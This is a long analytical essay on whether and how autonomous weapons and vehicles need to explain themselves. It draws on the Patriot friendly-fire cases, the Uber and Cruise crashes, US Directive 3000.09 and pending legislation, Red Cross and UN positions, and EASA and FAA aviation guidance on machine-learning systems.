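The record of this case also has gaps. According to Central Command's summary, in a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, whereas Hawley describes a false track. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found there was often too little data on the friendly-fire incidents to determine exactly what had failed. Without that data, engineers can't be sure whether to work on the interference or on the classification rules.

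### Hawley on monitoring and trust

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. After the shootings, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane also worried about their "absolute trust in automation".

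Hawley traced this trust to decisions made years before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but training and operating procedures never included this finding. Testers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors and never checked whether they could. Crews practised fixed drills and still believed that the system wouldn't confuse an aircraft with a missile. They lacked a plain account of when the system fails, which somebody could have given them before they deployed.

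Experience alone would not have taught Patriot crews how far to trust the system. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, and estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the system had got two of one million observations badly wrong, it would have been right 99.9998 per cent of the time. Yet US units fired in only eleven engagements, and two of those, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. A crew could have excellent grounds for trusting the system in general but much weaker grounds for trusting it when a hostile symbol appeared. To calibrate their trust, crews needed to know the error rate among engagements, or at least that it could be far higher than the overall rate.

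The Army later taught trainees to query the system about its classifications, which is close to asking for an explanation. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control, with new displays, software and training to support it. But in a test of upgraded software that ended in 2006, Hawley's team still saw simulated friendly-fire shootings and the conditions that lead to them. The crews were again poorly trained, so the test is weak evidence of how useful the new information would be to well-trained operators.

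By 2017 Hawley doubted whether people could reliably supervise such systems at all. He described an automated system with a poorly trained crew as, in effect, fully automated. He wanted operators to build trust through experience and to use difficult cases to learn when the system needs closer checking. His analysis supports explaining a system's limits in advance, but it gives less reason to expect that an explanation in the last minute will help an operator who has watched a quiet screen for hours.

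### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat, but Uber's automated driving system was in control. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the system classified the woman as the car approached.

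| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
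| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changing labels did so much damage because of an explicit rule. To predict where an object will be after a time τ, software can use its current position *x* and its velocity *v*:

$$x(\tau)=x+v\tau,\qquad v=\frac{x_{\text{now}}-x_{\text{before}}}{\Delta t}$$

The sensors tracked the woman's movement across the road, but whenever Uber's software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions and could not use them to calculate her velocity. It then treated her as stationary or assumed the usual behaviour for the class it had assigned, such as riding along the lane for a bicycle. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 3.5 metres, about the width of a traffic lane, in two and a half seconds. The software also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

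The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding the woman would have required harder braking than its limits allowed. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when this delay began. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, as it started to slow the car gently. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

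The operator's tablet showed the route and the car's movement but did not prompt her to act before the crash. For about five of the last six seconds, she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its log showed that she hadn't. Investigators could use the records to check her account and to trace the software's behaviour to particular design decisions. The logged labels don't show what in the sensor data led the software to classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, but investigators could still identify the rule about discarded positions as a fault.

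An alert at the start of the one-second delay would almost certainly have come too late. The car was then travelling at 19.3 metres a second and, from the recorded speeds, was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. Police tests found that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. With no communication delay, the time left for the operator to think was

$$t=\frac{22.3}{19.3}-\frac{19.3}{2\times 9}\approx 0.1\text{ seconds}$$

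The same calculation suggests that if the software had braked fully at once, it could just barely have stopped the car in time. This leaves out the short time brakes take to reach full force.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. A warning that the car had detected a nearby object it couldn't identify might have made this operator look up in time. But operators might soon ignore an alarm that sounded every time a label changed, and a visual display would compete with the road for their attention. The NTSB had a similar concern about the tablet, because Uber had replaced its two-person crews with a single operator, who now had to look away from the road to log events.

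Uber's later changes worked without any explanation to the operator. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for people crossing between crosswalks, and braked hard even when that would only reduce the impact. Uber also put a second person back in the car, added a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software detected the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and avoided her. Volvo's standard emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, avoided her in 17 of 20 simulated variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed ideal sensors.

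The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. It also noted that people get worse at noticing automation failures as those failures become rarer. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

### The Cruise robotaxi

A Cruise robotaxi with no operator on board ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

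The woman crossed the robotaxi's lane while the car was accelerating towards her. A learned model correctly predicted that she would be clear before the car arrived. Even so, California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. She then stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for the possibility that they would collide.

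The impact threw her into the robotaxi's lane. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently. Braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision, but the brake command came about half a second later and the car hit her at 18.6 mph. It ran over her, stopped, and wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it began to pull over, a manoeuvre intended to make the car safer after a crash. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before it detected a problem with its own movement and stopped again. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout.

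Remote assistance staff in Arizona received a three-second video of the collision and connected to the car within about five seconds, when it was already pulling over. According to Koopman, they seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. The vehicle's record was detailed enough to reconstruct its motion to fractions of a second, but Fortune (2024) reported that the internal investigation couldn't establish exactly what the staff had seen. This gap makes it hard to tell whether they needed a better display or a quicker way to pass on what they knew.

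The reasons for the car's behaviour were fairly clear. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. Koopman adds that the car's body hid much of her from its laser sensors at the moment of impact. Exponent found no hardware or software that had failed to work as designed.

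No explanation could have helped the remote staff prevent the pull-over, because the car didn't wait for them. Koopman argues that it should have needed their permission to move again. A message such as "pedestrian lost from tracking just before impact" would have been useful only under that rule, because someone could then have looked at the side camera and refused. Cruise issued a recall to change how the software behaved after a collision, which covered 950 vehicles according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The defect notice described cars that pulled over when they should have stayed where they were.

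Explanation did matter afterwards, when Cruise briefed the authorities. The Quinn Emanuel report (Cruise, 2024) found that more than 100 employees knew the car had dragged a pedestrian before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise's staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later. A Cruise employee could have promptly told officials this most important fact without any insight into a neural network. The legal duties to keep and share records such as this video differ between military and civilian vehicles.

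### The Amazon crash of 2026

The Amazon drone that hit power lines near Detroit relied partly on learned obstacle detection. Investigators will first need to find out from the drone's data whether its software detected the lines. If it did, the fault probably lies in planning or control, where engineers can often trace a decision step by step. If it didn't, the sensors may have been unable to pick out a thin cable, so explaining the network would add little and better sensors would help more. Explaining the network becomes important if the lines were clearly visible in the data and the detector still missed them, because engineers would need to know what it had responded to before they could judge where else it might fail.

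### How much the cases can prove

Four accidents are too few to show how often a lack of explanation causes harm, and these cases are among the best known because they ended badly. Patriot crews who trusted the software were also right nine times in 2003, and a more sceptical crew might have let a missile through. Accident reports rarely include the times an operator sensibly left the system alone, so they make trusting it look worse than it is.

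Hindsight also makes the right decision look easier than it was. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought that was unfair, since the board knew which information would turn out to matter. Claims that a better display would have saved someone have the same problem. A warning is easy to design for an accident that has already happened, but the display would also have to work on days when nothing was wrong, which experiments with operators can test directly.

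Some of the evidence comes from organisations with a stake in the result. Uber ran the simulation of its own improved software. Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report contained almost nothing about General Motors' part in events. The NTSB and the British inquiry were more independent of the companies that built the systems, although the British inquiry was military.

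The opacity of learned models did not prevent investigators from finding something to fix in any of the four cases. This may be partly because of how the vehicles were built. Uber's system had separate stages for classifying objects, predicting their paths and planning the car's movements, so its log contained labels that a person could read. An end-to-end network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking need not produce such labels. After a similar crash, investigators might have a complete recording of the network's inputs and outputs and still be unable to tell whether it had mistaken the woman for a bicycle, misjudged her path or failed to detect her at all.

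## What military rules require

Armed forces can require readable displays and logs before they buy a weapon, so that investigators have them after an accident. The best-known rule of this kind is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which is department policy rather than law. It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and an armed drone could be either. Autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, while semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

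### What Directive 3000.09 demands

Under the directive, designers must choose technology and data that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". "Explainable by" means that these personnel must be able to explain the technology, but the weapon doesn't have to produce explanations for them. An engineer who can describe which images a target detector was trained on, how testers checked it and where it fails might satisfy the clause without knowing why the detector reacted to a particular truck.

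The directive also doesn't define the clause's "relevant personnel", who could be engineers, testers, lawyers, commanders or operators. The clause requires designers to do only what is "appropriate" to the potential consequences of outside interference or of an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that nobody intended to target. A boat armed with anti-ship missiles presumably needs more explaining than a drone that jams radios, but the directive doesn't specify how much either needs.

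Separately, the interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This information is much like what the officer in the second Patriot shooting of 2003 lacked, a clear sign that the launchers would fire by themselves. An interface can provide it without giving reasons for the system's actions.

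The directive also repeats the department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020. The "traceable" principle calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operational methods.

| Requirement | What people must understand | Who | When senior officials check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability clause | Technologies and data sources | "Relevant personnel" | No separate check |
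| "Traceable" principle | The technology, its development and its operational methods | "Relevant personnel" | Before development and before fielding, together with the other AI principles |
| Interface clause | The system's status, and who does what | Trained operators | Before fielding |
| Training and doctrine | What the system can and can't do in realistic conditions | Operators and commanders | Before fielding |

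The last column refers to a review that most new autonomous weapons must pass twice. Before formal development, three senior officials verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the weapon will operate only within the time and area its commander intends, and that there are plans for testing. Before fielding, they look at test results, training, the interface and a legal review. The explainability clause isn't on either list. The officials consider it only as part of the general check on AI principles, so a weapon with good test results and a clear interface could plausibly pass even if nobody could say much about how its detector works.

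Some weapons are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and certain operator-supervised defensive systems, such as those that intercept sudden attacks on a base. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for others in cases of urgent military need. The explainability and interface clauses still apply to all these weapons. The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, such as reconnaissance drones or driverless supply trucks, although the wording of the 2020 principles covers the department's AI in general. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 version, told reporters that the directive doesn't cover early research in the science and technology phase either, according to Breaking Defense.

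The directive leaves two Pentagon offices to turn the AI principles into "concrete, testable requirements", and a weapon can't fail an explainability test until someone writes one. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report in which a congressional watchdog found that military AI projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects in the report included weapons for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

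### The rewrite of the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. On 16 September, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 directive as the Pentagon's rule on human judgment. The explainability clause therefore appears to remain in force, based on public evidence, but its future is uncertain.

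The order itself, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives some idea of what may replace it. It calls for military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and doesn't mention explainability. In the memorandum, controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An operator could do that with a good display and a stop button, without knowing the system's reasons. Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which engineers can do through training even when they can't interpret the result. The memorandum's list of research priorities includes the same four qualities and also omits explainability.

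A revised directive could still keep the clause and be consistent with the memorandum, which also requires rigorous testing. But nothing in the memorandum prevents officials from removing it. Horowitz told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that possible changes don't worry him very much because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. He thought Congress could do more good by writing the human role in decisions about force into law.

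### The Senate's draft law

A Senate committee tried to do this in its draft of the 2027 defence act, the annual law that sets US military policy. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes, the draft would make the directive's review process law and require the following of weapons:

- operators can supervise the weapon, intervene, stop it and take manual control;
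- controllers receive adequate monitoring data;
- the system keeps records of "target selection data and logic".

It would also set up a repository for data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are usually much more common than accidents, so a record of them could show operators and commanders the conditions in which a weapon tends to go wrong.

The requirement to record logic goes further than the directive, because it applies to individual choices of target. Software that follows explicit rules can meet it easily. For a learned detector, a log might show that at 14:03:22 the software classified an object as an armoured vehicle with a score of 0.91, that the threshold for an attack was 0.85, and that the object was inside the approved area. Those entries explain why the weapon attacked given that score, but not why the detector produced the score. The draft would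 need to define whether "logic" includes the reasons for the score and, if so, whether a post-hoc explanation is enough, since it may not reflect how the detector actually reached its result. The camera image, the software version and the score would be safer evidence, because engineers could use them to rerun the detector and experiment on it.

The committee's draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a stricter bill. According to Gizmodo, it would give a human commander the final say over any course of action an autonomous weapon takes and require detailed records of how people made decisions and selected targets. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported on another bill in July that would put human oversight into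 federal law.

The committee's wording is not yet law. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on its own bill and the one the House of Representatives passed in July. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had each released a version that day. The committee's announcement doesn't mention autonomous weapons, so the June draft is evidence of what the senators wanted but a poor guide to the final act.

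Testing could be a problem whatever the draft's wording. The draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

### NATO, the Red Cross and the UN talks

NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes "explainability and traceability" among its six principles of responsible use. The principle calls for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures. These are mainly ways for institutions to check a system. As in the US directive, how much the principle requires depends mostly on how "appropriately" is interpreted. A system might satisfy it without giving its operator any explanation during an entire mission.

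The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has a tougher position. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, on how long and over what area the weapon operates, and on the situations in which it may be used. People would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

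The Red Cross formula concerns the weapon's effects. A commander who knows that a drone will attack only radars, within a given valley, for the next 20 minutes, can explain its effects quite well without understanding its software. On a stricter reading, the commander must also be able to explain why the weapon destroyed a particular vehicle, which requires knowing what its detector responded to. Learned target recognition might satisfy the formula on the looser reading but not on the stricter one.

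Governments have debated binding rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2019 their expert group adopted eleven guiding principles, which hold that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons but don't mention explainability. More recent drafts centred on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The UN had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026. In July of that year, Just Security reported only modest progress and attributed this partly to disagreement over what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon.

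The American equivalent, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no more precise. Just Security points out that it has no agreed definition and that US diplomats defended its flexibility in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on the weapon and the setting. The argument is reasonable, but this flexibility lets a government accept the phrase without committing to any particular kind of explanation.

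### Does the law of war require reasons?

The legal case for explainable weapons starts from three duties in the law of war. Distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military.

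The argument then goes as follows:

1. These duties fall on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. A machine can't take them over.
2. To fulfil them, people have to judge in advance what an attack will do. "Expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage are both predictions.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects its own target, the commander has to predict what it will select, under all the conditions it could meet.
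4. A commander who can't make that prediction can't lawfully use the weapon.
5. Nobody can make the prediction for a learned controller by reading it, so the weapon must be explainable.

The first four steps are fairly strong. The fifth goes too far, because test results can also support a prediction. For example, artillery officers rely on measurements of how widely shells scatter, without knowing why a particular shell landed ten metres to the left.

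A simple calculation shows how far testing can take a commander. Suppose an armed drone searches an area for military trucks and can attack several times. Let *N* be the number of civilian vehicles in the area, *q* the probability that the drone attacks any one of them by mistake, and *h* the average number of civilians hurt in each mistaken attack. The expected number of civilian casualties is

$$E=N\,q\,h$$

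With 40 civilian vehicles, an error rate of 0.5 per cent and three casualties per mistake, *E* = 40 × 0.005 × 3 = 0.6. If the commander confines the drone to a stretch of road with five civilian vehicles, *E* falls to 0.075. These numbers are invented, and the law requires a commander's reasonable judgment, which no formula can replace. Still, the example shows why the Red Cross and the Pentagon both want limits on time and area. A commander can use these limits to reduce the harm a weapon can do, even if nobody fully understands the weapon.

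The weak point is *q*. A team could support a figure of 0.5 per cent with about 600 test encounters and no mistakes, but only for vehicles like those in the test. Suppose that ten of the 40 vehicles are tractors pulling trailers, which the testers never tried, and that the drone mistakes one in ten of those for a military truck. Expected casualties are then

$$10\times0.1\times3+30\times0.005\times3=3.45$$

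That is almost six times the commander's estimate. More testing would have revealed the problem if someone had thought to include tractors. If explanations of the model's decisions show engineers that the detector reacts mainly to a long, jointed outline, they can predict trouble with tractors and trailers and test for it. An enemy who discovered the same weakness could park decoys with that outline among civilian vehicles, so the engineers should find it first.

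The law requires a weapon's effects to be foreseeable, and for many weapons, testing their behaviour within tight limits can meet that requirement. Explanations of the model become necessary when the setting is too varied for tests to cover, or when an opponent is trying to fool the system. Even then, the people who need them are mostly engineers, testers and the lawyers who review weapons. The commander needs the resulting guidance, such as an instruction not to use the drone near farms at harvest time.

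To take precautions, a person who approves individual targets needs somewhat different information. That person needs to know what the software reports, what evidence it used and how old the evidence is. According to NOTUS, the United States mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school in 2026 that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Showing the data's date next to the label might have helped more than any analysis of a neural network. The directive's requirement for transparent data sources is more relevant to such a case than its requirement for explainable technology.

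### Wood's objection

The philosopher Nathan Wood made the best-known sceptical case in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), which criticised both the Pentagon and the Red Cross. Wood thinks people overestimate what explainable AI can do for armed forces, but he does not oppose it. Many autonomous weapons use no AI, so there is nothing to explain with the new methods. Most of the rest use fairly simple AI that engineers can easily explain. Only a small group of systems is truly opaque, and Wood argues that even for these, explanations mainly help the people who design and repair the systems and are far less useful to those who deploy them.

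For users, Wood puts more weight on how well people and machines work as a team, which depends on training and on familiarity with the system's strengths and limits. An explanation could damage this teamwork by leading users to think that an explainable system is unlikely to make mistakes. The accident record partly supports Wood. The Patriot crews in 2003 supervised a system that ran on ordinary programmed rules, and they mostly lacked a clear display and an honest account of the system's errors.

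The claim that military AI is mostly simple has become less accurate. Just Security describes the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025 that can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without a radio link to an operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the targeting software behind the drones, which combines sensor data and selects what to strike, should itself count as a weapon system. If that's right, the rules cover a much larger amount of complex software than a list of individual missiles and drones suggests.

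Defenders of the directive can also answer Wood's point about users, because "relevant personnel" can reasonably mean designers and troubleshooters. Wood's argument then supports the clause and counts only against reading it as a promise to operators. The distinction between designers and users also isn't always sharp. A commander who chooses where to send a drone is a user, but needs to know what causes its detector to make mistakes. Engineers may have to use explanation methods to find that out before anyone can put it in a training manual.

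Wood's warning about false confidence is a claim about how people behave, so only experiments with operators can settle it.

### Who answers for a mistake

Explanations are also supposed to help assign responsibility. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a learning machine causes harm that nobody could have predicted or controlled. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, the programmers can say that they couldn't foresee its choice, the commander can say that she didn't make that choice, and punishing the weapon would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

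The Pentagon assigns responsibility in advance. An official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This settles who has to answer questions, but a criminal conviction would usually also require proof that the accused intended the harm or knew it would happen. Human Rights Watch (2023) found the directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability.

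Critics of the gap argument reply that a commander who sends out a weapon without knowing what it will do is responsible for taking that risk. This seems right for a weapon known to be erratic, but it works less well for one that passed every test and then did something nobody expected.

Explanations given before a mission probably do more to establish responsibility than those given afterwards. If a commander learns in a briefing that a drone mistakes tractors for military trucks and sends it over farmland anyway, she can't later claim that an attack on a tractor was unforeseeable. If nobody told her, attention shifts to the engineers and officials who knew or should have checked. An explanation after the attack can distinguish a design fault from misuse, but it can't change what people knew at the time.

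Some disputes over responsibility have little to do with the model. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, so the drones search for them one by one, and one of their attacks breaks the law of war. It is unclear whether the commander is responsible, because the formation she approved as a target no longer existed. A rule requiring the swarm to get new approval when a formation breaks up would resolve this, but a perfect explanation of how each drone recognised a tank would not.

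### The pressure of speed

Asking again takes time, and armed forces buy autonomous systems largely to save time. In its 2023 AI strategy, the Pentagon aimed for "fast, precise and resilient kill chains". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Oliverio reports that the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She said that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, and doubted whether someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation soon enough to stop it.

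The time a person has to review each attack depends on staffing as well as technology. NOTUS mentions reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran. One officer reviewing all of them would have had 86 seconds for each. Twenty officers working around the clock would have had almost 29 minutes for each, enough to check where a target's label came from and when somebody last confirmed it. An armed force that automates its targeting and then cuts its reviewing staff loses that time, however good the explanations are.

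An operator who has only a few seconds to read an explanation will still appear in the log as the person who approved the attack. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame for a system she barely controlled. A rule that requires explanations but sets no minimum time for reading them could make her position worse, since a prosecutor could point out that the reasons were on her screen.

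An operator cannot receive an explanation during an attack by a weapon like the V2U, which can operate without a radio link. The log may also be lost, because a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own records. The Senate's draft would require manufacturers to keep records of target selection. The drone might send them in a short burst of data before impact, but jamming could block the transmission. For such weapons, almost all the understanding that the rules require has to come before launch, from tests, training and limits on where the weapon may go.

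## What civil safety rules require

Civil regulators have been more specific than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 about who needs an explanation of an autonomous vehicle, and when. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts safety rules for the EU, has done the most detailed work. International rules for ships and driverless cars, and US plans for drones, focus on goals that a company must show it has met.

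Aviation needed new rules because its usual way of approving software doesn't work for neural networks. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, engineers trace each requirement to a piece of design, then to code and tests, and back again. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that a trained network can't be traced this way, because its behaviour comes from weights that no requirement specifies. EUROCAE, a European standards body, set December 2026 as its target for ED-324, the first standard dedicated to aviation AI.

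### EASA's levels of AI

In EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the operator's need for explanation depends on how much authority the software has. A summary that EASA (2026) presented in September adds a Level 0 for software that processes information with no link to decisions.

| Level | Who decides and acts | What the operator needs explained |
|---|---|---|
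| 1A | The person, with better information | Nothing beyond existing display rules |
| 1B | The person, with software suggesting options | Enough to judge the suggestion |
| 2A | Software does agreed tasks under full human oversight | Enough to work alongside it |
| 2B | Person and software share and reassign tasks | Enough to discuss a plan with it |
| 3A | Software, though a person can override it | Enough to override it when necessary |
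| 3B | Software alone | Nothing, because there is no operator |

EASA's example of Level 3A is a person on the ground managing several drones. Most self-flying delivery drones would probably fall under Level 3A, but the 2024 paper only outlines Level 3 and sets detailed objectives for Levels 1 and 2.

### Explanations for operators

The concept paper defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes operators, who need explanations that fit their task, from engineers, certifiers and investigators, who want much more detail about how the system works internally. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) counts three kinds of explainability in EASA's approach, because it treats development and the period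 after operation separately.

An explanation is relevant to operators if they can use it to assess whether a decision is appropriate. A merely persuasive explanation would not meet this standard. A relevant explanation might include the system's goal, the factors it weighed and the sources of its data.

EASA's advice on timing also fits fast vehicles fairly well. Software that is about to lower an aircraft's landing gear should inform the crew first, because the action changes how the aircraft flies. When time is critical, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and allows it to come afterwards. Operators can also rely on what they learned about the system in training, which EASA calls "latent explainability".

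The advice on trust is weaker. EASA recognises that a warning about a malfunction won't increase an operator's trust, and shouldn't be expected to. But it also suggests that operators who trust the system may accept less detail, while those who distrust it may ask for more. If designers followed that suggestion, overconfident crews like those operating Patriot in 2003 would get the least information.

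EASA also requires explanations to be valid, which comes close to requiring faithfulness. The paper suggests ways to meet EASA's objectives for clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but none for validity. A manufacturer could produce a clear, prompt explanation but have no agreed way to show that it is true.

### Explanations for engineers and investigators

Engineers must identify and document the methods they use to explain a model. For networks that process images, EASA's examples include saliency maps and simpler models that approximate the network around one decision. EASA describes the list as illustrative and expects better methods to emerge.

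Under the monitoring objectives in the same part of the paper, the system should also estimate its confidence in each output and detect when inputs, outputs or confidence leave their approved limits. A drone could then warn its operator that the light is too low for its detector without explaining how the detector works.

The recording requirements are more concrete. Investigators must be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident and identify when cooperation between the person and the software failed. This may require images of the operator's workstation. A similar record from Cruise's remote assistance centre could have shown what its staff saw in 2023. Recording equipment on an aircraft needs crashworthy memory that keeps its data without power.

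Recording every input is difficult because one uncompressed high-definition colour camera running at 30 frames a second produces about 187 megabytes of data a second, or 11 gigabytes a minute. Compression makes this manageable but discards detail, so an engineer who replays the compressed video may not get the same output from the network. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by storing the exact input only for a short period before and after each unusual manoeuvre.

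### How much of EASA's guidance is binding

EASA can make a concept paper binding on a particular project, even though the paper isn't law. It did so in *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after applicants proposed to put neural networks in aircraft. EASA found that its specifications for small aeroplanes didn't adequately cover explainability, so it required applicants to meet every applicable objective in the first edition of the concept paper.

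General rules are still being developed. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, they cover Levels 1 and 2 and include explanations for operators. They exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and those that keep learning in service. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

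In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, the newest edition of its concept paper, which adds guidance on reinforcement learning and on Level 3, where the operator may be remote or absent. Comments were due by 12 August. EASA's draft guidance therefore covers a remotely supervised drone with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but its proposed rules do not.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, said in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that systems nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. EASA is more permissive, accepting that engineers may never fully understand how a learned system works. It plans to manage the remaining risk in other ways, such as restricting how critical the learned part may be. Under the 2024 paper, it would at first accept supervised learning only below the two highest assurance levels, which are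 for software whose failure would be most dangerous.

### The FAA's approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has published less detailed guidance, a short 2024 roadmap of principles for AI safety assurance. The agency plans to work within existing certification requirements, begin with lower-risk uses, and treat software frozen after training separately from software that keeps learning. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility stays with the people who design and operate it. EASA, by contrast, writes about "human-AI teaming" and expects AI systems to become teammates. The agencies cooperate, and Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA in the group that helped develop EASA's proposal.

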